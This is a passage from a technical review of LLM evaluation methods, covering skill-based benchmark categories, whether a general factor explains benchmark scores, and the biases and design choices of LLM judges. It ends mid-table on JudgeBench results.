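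A model can also do badly on a slice because it lacks another skill that the same items require. To isolate single skills, the researchers turned individual solution steps into short questions, such as which notes appear on a stave, and asked a model each question five times. If its answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Across 60 skills, models contradicted themselves more often where their slice accuracy was lower, with a correlation of −0.675. This is decent evidence that many of the slices measure roughly the skills they are named after.

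### EvalTree and SCAN

Skill-slices overlap, since one item can belong to many of them. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, instead arrange a benchmark's items in a tree, with broad abilities near the top and narrow ones further down. They build the tree in four steps:

1. **Annotate.** GPT-4o mini reads each item and its reference solution, and writes a phrase describing the skill required, leaving out the details of the item.
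2. **Embed.** A second model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. **Cluster.** An algorithm tries splitting the items into anywhere from two to ten groups and keeps the split with the tightest, best-separated groups. It then splits each group in the same way, and continues until the groups no longer divide cleanly.
4. **Describe.** Working from the bottom up, GPT-4o mini writes a phrase for each group that covers everything below it.

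On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on calculating combinations and arrangements and 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

To find a model's weaknesses, EvalTree runs a binomial test at each node, or group of items, in its tree. The user picks an accuracy threshold, and the test gives the probability of a result at least as low as the observed one if the model's true accuracy equaled that threshold. With a 40% threshold, a model that solves 3 out of 20 items counts as weak at the 5% level, because the probability is 1.6%. A model that solves 4 does not count as weak, because the probability is 5.1%.

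EvalTree reports a weak node only if all its larger subgroups are also weak. If a model does badly in algebra overall but well on the four basic operations, the search moves down to find the part of algebra where the model is weak. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of nodes tested, and leave users to account for this when they choose the threshold.

Nobody knows a real model's full list of weaknesses, so the researchers simulated a model with ten known ones. In one of these tests, they scored each method's list of weaknesses by F1, which is higher when the list includes more of the true weaknesses and fewer false ones. EvalTree scored 0.75, and two earlier methods scored 0.64 and 0.52. But the researchers built the simulation on the assumption that weaknesses correspond to skills one can name, so it can't show whether real models' weaknesses do.

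A training experiment comes closer to testing whether the categories name separate abilities. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 training problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. After training on them, Llama's accuracy on MATH rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, about 2.5 times the gain from the same number of general mathematics problems. A developer would find these categories useful whether or not they are separate abilities. To show that they are separate, researchers would need to find that training on one skill improved it more than the others.

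SCAN builds its tree from real prompts. Wang and colleagues started with a small handmade tree and a large pool of tags that GPT-4o had written for Chatbot Arena prompts. To place a new tag, a model compares it with the tags at one level and decides whether it is already there, belongs beside them, or belongs under one of them. If it belongs under one, the model repeats the comparison one level down, so it never has to consider the whole tree at once, which would be hard even for a strong model. A later pass merges duplicates and splits tags that combine two ideas, such as "science fiction fanfiction". For tags with too few real prompts, the researchers had models write new requests from pieces of real ones.

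The researchers tested 21 models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had the highest total score but ranked seventh in roleplay. In coding, it did well in Python and JavaScript but less well in C and Java, and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B beat it in C and C#. Within engineering knowledge, it ranked first in computer science and aerospace but eleventh in bioengineering. The bioengineering result needs checking on new items because the researchers' software had searched for categories with unusually uneven results, and a tag may have as few as 19 requests. These categories are also mostly topics rather than abilities. A model might be weak in C because it was trained on less C code or because C programs require careful memory management, and a developer would fix those two problems differently.

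### A weakness that came from the voters

A category can contain similar items and still give a misleading score. Zeng and colleagues built a tree of categories for Chatbot Arena, ranked 64 models at each node by users' votes, and looked for nodes where strong models ranked unexpectedly low. One was "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts". At that node, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, two small and much weaker models, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

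Many of the prompts at this node were toxic requests, which GPT-4 and Claude tended to refuse and the weaker models tended to fulfil. A developer who saw only the node's label might have concluded that GPT-4 needed training in tactful communication. A moderation tool flagged 19.5% of the prompts at this node as toxic, compared with 4.7% in the whole dataset, and the true shares were probably higher because the tool misses many cases. When the tool had flagged only one of the two answers in a comparison, voters preferred the flagged answer 50.9% of the time overall and 86.8% of the time at this node.

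The percentage for the node matches 33 out of 38 votes, so the sample may have been small, but the preference is far too lopsided to be chance. GPT-4 lost because of what the voters rewarded, which Zeng and colleagues call a flaw in Arena's method, since developers train models to refuse such requests. Some voters would presumably disagree, especially if a model had refused a harmless joke. The ranking at this node depends as much on the graders' standards as on the models' abilities, and sorting the prompts better wouldn't change that.

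The tree was still useful, because a single overall ranking would have hidden the problem. The researchers found the explanation only by reading the prompts and answers. Anyone who finds a surprising category score should do the same before trying to fix the model.

### Whether categories measure different things

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with traits such as openness to experience, which they can't measure directly. A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applies two classic requirements to benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability should correlate, so a model that does better than average on one mathematics benchmark should do better than average on another. Discriminant validity means that tests of the same ability should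 correlate more with each other than with tests of something else. If a mathematics benchmark correlates as well with geography trivia as with other mathematics benchmarks, there is little reason to think it measures mathematics in particular.

Burnell and colleagues' data show how a category can meet the first requirement but fail the second. Across 29 models, results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, correlated at 0.96 with results on MATH and at 0.97 with results on BBQ, the bias test. Much of this is probably due to two closely related InstructGPT models, which scored far above the other 27 on everything that required reasoning. Two such outliers can produce high correlations between almost any tests on which they both excel.

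HELM's labels also only partly matched the data. In one of Burnell and colleagues' analyses, five of the eight tasks that HELM labels "reasoning" grouped together, but two others grouped with reading comprehension and one didn't fit any group. GSM8K and MATH were in the same group as abstract pattern puzzles. These data therefore don't support treating "mathematics" and "reasoning" as separate abilities, as MT-Bench does, but they cover only 29 models from 2020 to 2023, so the two could still be separate in current models.

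Kearns found more variety among 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and logic tasks. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that involve looking up facts in a structured list, but only 0.11 between judging statements about sports and working out who is lying.

### The argument from a general factor

If most benchmarks correlate with one another, perhaps categories hardly matter. The argument has three premises:

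1. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.
2. A single general factor accounts for most of the differences in their scores.
3. If so, once you know a model's overall score, its category scores tell you little more.

The data support the first premise. The average correlation between tests was 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' study and 0.64 in Kearns'. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an average correlation of 0.82 among eight benchmarks.

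Researchers test the second premise with factor analysis or principal component analysis. Factor analysis models each score as a combination of a few hidden abilities plus error. Principal component analysis starts by finding the first component, the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. If scores on K benchmarks are standardized and every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component explains a share (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the total variance. With five benchmarks, that share is 90% when r is 0.875 and 20% when r is 0.

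Several studies have found a dominant factor or component. Kearns describes two such studies from 2024, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ruan and colleagues. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports one, based on scores collected by Artificial Analysis.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
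| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Ilić and Gignac tried to fit separate abilities taken from research on human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They couldn't get an acceptable fit and ended up with one general factor and one mixed factor for reading, writing and knowledge. Epoch AI, a research group, relies on the same pattern in its Capabilities Index, which estimates a single capability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks.

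Burnell and colleagues are the exception, as they found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. These were only moderately correlated, and instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. A single factor can't represent a change that raises one ability and lowers another. However, the statistical fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models.

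### What the general factor might be

A dominant factor could partly reflect model size rather than an ability, because larger models do better at most things. Kearns tested this on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Adjusting for the number of parameters lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the overlap. For all 19 tasks, estimates based on a model's other results also predicted its score better than its size did.

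Kearns then fitted a model that included size and used an S-shaped curve to relate ability to scores. The dominant factor split into two large ones, at 41% and 36%, and a smaller one at 14%. Kearns credits this to separating size from ability. But a version with the curve and without size gave almost the same result, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have caused the split. Even the number of factors can apparently depend on how the analyst scales the scores.

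Whether categories appear to name separate abilities also depends on the tests. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, and all have answers that a program can check. Burnell and colleagues note that their tasks left out creative work such as poems and novels. High correlations among tests like these are very weak evidence about whether writing or roleplay is a separate ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own 75% figure as a limitation of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

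### Why two close models can still differ

The third premise is the weakest. Even a factor that explains 90% of the variance can leave differences that a user would notice. Suppose scores on a coding benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, and general ability accounts for 90% of the variance. The other 10% corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.3 points (20 × √0.1). The gap in coding scores between two models with equal general ability would then have a standard deviation of about 9 points (6.3 × √2), or about 14 points if general ability explained 75% of the variance. On a benchmark with a thousand items, sampling noise would account for only a small part of these gaps.

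The share of variance explained by the general factor also depends on which models are in the sample. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the reasoning models of late 2024 and after. Krakauer points out that such a range inflates correlations, because the early models are worse than the late ones at everything. Someone choosing a model today usually compares a few strong ones. If the standard deviation of their general ability were only about a third of that in the full sample, and everything else stayed the same, the general factor's share would fall from 90% to 50%.

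Krakauer's results for separate periods fit this, though weakly. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following months, and 64% among those from September 2024 on. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models had begun to specialise. But the last group contained only four models, and with so few, even unrelated scores would produce a large first component.

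The smaller components can also carry useful information. Ruan and colleagues predicted results on new tasks best with three components, although the first alone explained about 80% of the variance. In Krakauer's data, the second component separated GSM8K and a coding benchmark from MATH and a benchmark of hard science questions. If that pattern holds up, "mathematics" combines two different things, and separating routine from difficult reasoning might be more informative than separating subjects.

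The routing experiment is the most direct evidence against the third premise. The three models were almost equal overall, so if only general ability mattered, choosing between them item by item should have gained nothing. The gain of about 3% is useful, but it suggests that it usually made little difference which of the three models answered.

### What evidence would decide

To measure how much categories help in choosing between close models, a study could take many pairs of current models with nearly equal overall scores and compare their gaps in each category on two benchmarks by different authors. More factor analyses of models ranging from the weakest to the strongest won't settle this question. If the mathematics gap on one benchmark predicts the mathematics gap on the other better than it predicts the gaps in coding or writing, then mathematics is a useful category for comparing those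 models. If it predicts all the gaps equally well, the category adds nothing to a more general score. If it predicts none of them, the original gap was probably due to chance or a peculiarity of one benchmark.

Researchers could use the same study to test whether grouping the items by the authors' labels, by topic or by discovered skill best predicts the gaps on new items. They should include writing and roleplay, which the factor analyses mostly leave out, and have people or judges with different standards grade the answers. If a gap in writing disappears when the graders change, as GPT-4's apparent weakness in "inclusive communication" probably would, the gap reflects the graders' preferences at least as much as the models' abilities.

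## How an LLM judge produces a score

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compares answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B to a question about business etiquette in Japan. The prompt begins with instructions to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The question follows, then the two answers, labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". GPT-4 must write a short explanation and end with a code for A, B or a tie that a program can read.

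When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 wrote that it was more detailed and better organised, citing its coverage of dress code and language. When Vicuna's answer came first, GPT-4 wrote that Vicuna's was more detailed, citing its advice to use people's titles and avoid direct eye contact. Each explanation sounds sensible and cites something that is in the answer, so someone who read only one of them could not tell that the order had decided the verdict.

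Zheng and colleagues counted a win for a model only if the judge preferred its answer in both orders, so this comparison is a tie. For a follow-up question, they put both complete conversations in one prompt and instructed the judge to focus on the second turn. When they put the two turns in separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes misidentified the earlier answer that the follow-up referred to.

A category of ten two-turn questions produces 20 verdicts for each pair of models. If a model has W wins, L losses and T ties against another, its win rate is

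win rate = W / (W + L + T).

Some testers count each tie as half a win, which gives (W + T/2) / (W + L + T), and others leave ties out, which gives W / (W + L). With nine wins, five losses and six ties, these formulas give 60% and 64%, compared with 45% for W / (W + L + T). A published win rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says how ties count. The MT-Bench category win rates given earlier use W / (W + L + T), averaged over all of a model's opponents.

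### From win rates to ratings

An average win rate depends on the opponents, so a model can improve its score just by facing weaker ones. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each model i a strength θᵢ, such that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C equally often. The model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), even if nobody has compared the two. Multiplying the strengths by about 174 converts them to the Elo scale of Arena's ratings.

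This only works if the models can be placed on a single scale from weak to strong. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce its verdicts. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for such contradictions in small groups of answers and found them in about 15% of groups when the judge was Llama 3.1 70B. Most involved ties. For example, a judge might call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. This pattern seems fairly harmless to me, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

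### Four grading formats

| Format | What the judge sees | Main strength | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The question and two answers | Can pick up small differences | The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models |
| Single-answer grading | The question and one answer | Needs one call per answer | Scores are coarse and can shift when the judge changes |
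| Reference-guided grading | A correct solution as well | Helps the judge notice errors | Someone has to supply a correct solution |
| Rubric grading | A list of criteria as well | Applies the same criteria to every answer | Someone has to write criteria that cover what matters |

Testers can add a reference answer or a rubric to either of the first two formats. The choice between those two depends largely on how many calls to the judge each requires. Comparing every pair among 30 models on MT-Bench's 160 turns, in both orders, takes 139,200 calls, while grading each answer once takes 4,800. Testers often compromise by comparing every model with one fixed baseline, so that the number of calls grows only in proportion to the number of models.

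The two formats can also disagree. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, Wang, Song and colleagues found that single scores and pairwise verdicts conflicted for 23% of pairs. They blame much of this on coarse scales, because two answers of different quality often get the same score on a five-point scale. Suppose the judge's next-word probabilities are 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 5 on one answer, and 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 3 on another. Both answers get a 4, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6. Using such averages on a finer scale reduced the conflicts to 15%, but many companies don't let users see these probabilities.

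Reference answers help most on questions with a definite solution, such as mathematics problems, but a judge doesn't always use them as intended. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether answers to factual questions contained the reference answer. On one dataset, its kappa with human graders was 0.63 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), lower than that of three smaller models. They suspected that GPT-4 was bringing in too much outside knowledge. When they told it not to "overthink", its kappa rose to 0.73.

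### Position bias and swapping the order

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by having GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. When they swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so part of its bias was towards the label "Assistant A".

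This was a hard test, because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested newer judges on pairs of MT-Bench answers from different models, and such answers usually differ more. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed. On JudgeBench, a harder set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, the median was 17%. The researchers had switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so those judges might do better in normal use.

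Other recent tests found much more position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries and could not declare a tie. Swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 79% for GPT-4o mini on one set of long texts. The rate seems to depend on the judge, the similarity and length of the answers, and whether ties are allowed, so a rate measured on one benchmark may not apply to another.

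Position bias can also favour the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. The model chose the second summary in both orders on 794 of these pairs and the first in both orders on one. Running the same prompt again doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B had the most reproducible verdicts of the judges Norman and colleagues tested, but also the strongest position bias.

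A judge's verdict can depend on the order of the options without being a guess. The judges in *Tampered ML* (2026) compared an original research design with a version with a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time. So it could find the flaw, but whether it did depended partly on the order.

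Testers can deal with position bias by judging each pair in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did, or by choosing the order at random. Suppose position alone decides 30% of comparisons, and the judge picks model A in 80% of the rest. With random order, A's expected win rate is 71% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%), because the position-driven verdicts pull it towards 50%. With both orders, A gets 56% wins, 14% losses and 30% ties. Using both orders takes twice as many judgments, but it shows how many verdicts depended on position.

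Treating inconsistent verdicts as ties can leave few comparisons with a winner. In *WARP* (2026), this rule produced tie rates of 46% to 71% for three judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that it slightly raised agreement with people on MT-Bench but lowered accuracy on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The losses ranged from 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 11 points for GPT-4o. Every LLMBar comparison has a right answer, so a tie counts as a mistake even if the judge was right in one of the two orders.

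A better prompt can reduce the number of ties. With swapping alone, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 33% ties on MT-Bench. When Soumik also gave it a rubric and asked for step-by-step reasoning, ties fell to 12.5% and its agreement with people rose from 59% to 69.5%. The same combination did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is worth testing on each judge before paying for it.

### Length and formatting

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour a longer answer even when the extra text doesn't improve it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased items before the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. The prompt included an instruction to ignore length, but this wasn't enough to prevent the bias in the weaker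 judges.

Recent studies seem to disagree about whether LLM judges still favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length for any of their 21 judges. Soumik gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The share of verdicts for the long answer minus the share for the short one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

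Norman and colleagues tested all five of these models too, so the choice of judges can't explain the disagreement. The most likely explanation is the choice of answers. Answers from different models differ in many ways besides length, and these differences can easily outweigh or mask a preference for padding. Soumik's pairs isolate that preference, but may therefore exaggerate how much it matters in ordinary comparisons.

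Formatting had a larger effect than length for four of Soumik's five judges. Each judge compared the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred the formatted version, scoring about +0.7 on the same scale, while Llama scored +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges with the strongest preference. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap is large enough that testers should consider removing formatting before judging, at least where layout isn't part of the task.

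Testers can also correct for length afterwards. Soumik cites the length-controlled win rates that Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. The basic idea is to add length to a model of the judge's preferences:

log-odds that the judge prefers A = (θ_A − θ_B) + β × (length of A − length of B).

The tester estimates β from many comparisons, then calculates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. A model that wins 60% of comparisons has log-odds of about 0.4. If its extra length accounts for all of the 0.4, its corrected win rate is 50%.

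But longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more useful detail. Soumik also cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. A length correction that penalizes padding and useful detail alike will score thorough models somewhat too low. It probably makes more sense for casual chat than for a request for a full safety checklist.

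### Self-preference

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers by more than their quality justifies. It is hard to measure because the best model in a comparison should prefer its own answers. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates given by LLM judges with those given by people. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Because the judges also favoured some other models and the data were limited, the researchers couldn't say whether these differences were due to self-preference.

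Later studies have tried to control for answer quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks at cases where the judge's own answer is the worse one, and tests whether the judge chooses it more often than it chooses a similarly bad answer from a comparable model. Without that baseline, ordinary errors on hard questions can be mistaken for self-preference.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) shows that uncontrolled scores can be misleading. Among ten judges, Kimi K2.6 scored its own output 1.09 points higher than other models' output on average, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers added controls.

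Self-preference persisted in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. The researchers compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the ranks other judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even after the researchers adjusted for position and for how generous each judge was. Hiding the models' names barely reduced the effect, and removing the rubric didn't weaken it.

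A judge could favour its own answers without recognising them as its own. If a model tends to treat a particular warning or test as essential, it will include that warning or test in its answers and reward it when grading. This would explain why hiding the models' names doesn't help. The bias would then be partly a difference in standards, and only an expert could say which standards are right.

The safest precaution is to keep a model from judging its own answers, but this may not be enough, because models from the same developer can have similar preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats a judge's preference for models from its own developer as a separate bias from preference for its own answers, and cites earlier work that found it even when judges graded with rubrics.

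### Panels of several judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote or by averaging their scores. Verga and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human graders was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, and GPT-4's was 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much. Its lead was largest on the first set, but a better prompt raised GPT-4's kappa there to 0.73, so some of that gap came from the prompt.

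The usual argument for panels assumes that judges make mistakes independently. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time, and with nine judges it is right 98% of the time. But judges often make the same mistakes. If every pair of judges' errors has the same correlation ρ, then n judges carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

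independent ones. With ρ = 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.6. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found roughly this in practice. Its nine judges were worth about two independent votes, and adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit.

Asking the same model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B was 46.3% accurate on LLMBar with one vote and 48.2% with five. When all the judges used the same prompt, mixing model families didn't make their errors independent either.

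*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared panels with the best single judge on seven sets of graded answers, and no panel was reliably better on any of them. The comparison favored the single judge, because the researchers chose it by its results on the same answers. A tester who doesn't know which judge is best may still prefer a panel to avoid relying on a bad judge. Panels can also cancel biases that point in opposite directions, such as each judge's preference for its own answers, but they can't correct an error that most members share.

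### How much the judge's design matters

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten reasoning models as judges. In the rating tasks, the models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 or so for toxicity. For each task, they combined the ten models with three levels of prompt detail and four numerical scales, which gave 120 designs, or 240 across both tasks. Between 10 and 15 people had also rated each sentence.

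The average rating from a design typically differed from the human average by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but the choice of scale alone could shift the average by up to 0.93 points. Judges tended to overrate toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, perhaps because zero looks neutral when it should mean moderately toxic. More detailed prompts reduced this overrating. No model was consistently the best judge. GLM-5.3, for example, ranked first in four of the toxicity designs and ninth in two others. Averaging three judges based on different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by more than a third.

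The second task was to decide whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered 600 difficult exam questions correctly. The judges saw each question, Gemini's answer and the verified correct answer. The researchers tested every combination of the ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, which made 60 designs. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Lower reasoning effort made no real difference, probably because comparing an answer with a known solution takes much less reasoning than finding the solution.

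Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and going from the shortest prompt to the longest lowered it from 81.3% to 52.4% on average.

These shifts apply only to the judge's errors, so they have a much smaller effect on the evaluated model's score. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 mistakes on 600 items. At 81% leniency, about 17 are false passes and 4 are false failures, which makes the model's score about 2 points too high. At 52%, the two kinds of error almost cancel out. At the same accuracy, a 56-point shift in leniency would change the score by about 4 points. That could reorder two close models if testers use a different judge for each, but it is much less of a problem if they use the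 same judge for both.

The accuracy figure also needs some caution because the correct labels came partly from the judges. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on an item, the researchers accepted the majority verdict. They resolved only the other 47 items by hand. A mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct. On those 47 items, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

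### Simple prompts and itemised rubrics

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using a rubric for RAND, a US research organisation:

- **Single rubric:** the judge gets the whole rubric and gives a score in one call.
- **List of items:** the judge checks each criterion in a separate call, and a program adds up the points.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
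- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail before grading begins.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The researchers tested five judge models on student essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to specialist biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. They measured how far the judges' scores were from expert scores on average, as a percentage of the scale. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, with a dash where they didn't test a method.

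| Task | Single rubric | List of items | Decomposition | Metaprompting | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 13.4 | – | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Harmful requests | 9.8 | – | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Biology questions | 12.0 | 14.4 | – | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| DNA orders | 3.8 | 8.6 | – | 13.3 | 18.8 |

In the table's comparisons, the single rubric was best or nearly best on every task, which is evidence that extra steps didn't help. RAND's headline result is a 9 to 25 point reduction in error compared with baseline judges. Those judges used essentially the same rubric but ran on weaker models, so the reduction mostly shows the benefit of a better model.

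Dev and colleagues suspect that optimisation fitted the prompt too closely to the artificial examples. Decomposition did worst on the harmful requests, where the human graders had made a yes-or-no decision. Splitting that decision into subcriteria may have given partial credit for irrelevant features.

The biology questions provide some evidence for itemised grading. Each had its own list of 1 to 22 points that an answer should contain, and checking these one at a time reduced the error for three of the five judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved most, with its error falling from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the two strongest judges, did slightly worse. With only 48 questions, most of these differences could be due to chance, but the pattern makes sense if weaker models lose track of a long list. On the DNA orders, checking items separately was worse for all five judges.

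"Itemised" can describe either the rubric or the way the judge applies it, and this distinction helps reconcile these results. RAND's comparison suggests that capable judges can usually apply an itemised rubric in one call, and that having a model rewrite or split up a rubric can make grading worse. It is not evidence against having experts list what a good answer should contain, because even the single rubric for the biology questions was an itemised list written by biologists with doctorates.

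The content of the items probably matters more than their number. A specific criterion such as "names the correct control experiment" gives the judge information it may not have, while a general one such as "is accurate" adds almost none. Soumik tested a general rubric that scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. It changed each judge's agreement with people on MT-Bench by at most about 2 points, and lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 58.5%.

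None of RAND's judges was a reasoning model, and current models may handle long lists better. Researchers could separate the two meanings of "itemised" by having experts and a model each write criteria for the same questions, then having the same judges apply each set both in one call and in separate calls.

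## Why judges are more reliable in some categories than in others

A category can be hard for an LLM judge for two reasons. In mathematics, coding and specialist subjects, there is usually a right verdict, but the judge may be unable to work it out. In matters of style, empathy or usefulness, well-informed people often disagree, so there may be no single right verdict. A stronger model or a reference answer can help a judge check a calculation. Neither helps much with a short story that two editors rank differently, because someone first has to decide whose taste the score should represent.

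Many answers need to be judged both on correctness and on qualities that people disagree about. A doctor can say whether advice about chest pain is medically correct, but doctors and patients may disagree about whether it is reassuring enough. A single score from 1 to 10 combines the two judgments.

### Solving a problem and grading an answer to it

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. With the usual prompt, it failed in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and giving it a reference answer reduced them to 3.

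GPT-4 wrote the reference answers without seeing the other models' attempts, so it could probably solve most of the problems it had graded wrongly. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 solved an elementary question when asked it separately, but graded it wrongly because the answers in the prompt misled it. A language model's next words depend on everything in its prompt, so a confident wrong derivation probably makes the same wrong steps more likely. With only ten questions, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance, but the drop from 14 to 3 is unlikely to be.

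Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a larger test in which every pair of answers has a known winner. They gave GPT-4o the same hard question several times and checked each answer with an automatic grader. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a correct answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, they are similar in style, and a judge can't easily use style to choose between them. The team also had GPT-4o mini check the answers, and dropped those that the grader had rejected only for their format.

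This left 350 pairs, with 154 on exam knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on competition mathematics and 42 on programming contests. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as mistakes, so the usual 50% benchmark for guessing is misleading. A judge that guessed at random each time would choose correctly in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. A judge with a consistent preference unrelated to correctness would be expected to score 50%.

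| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% |
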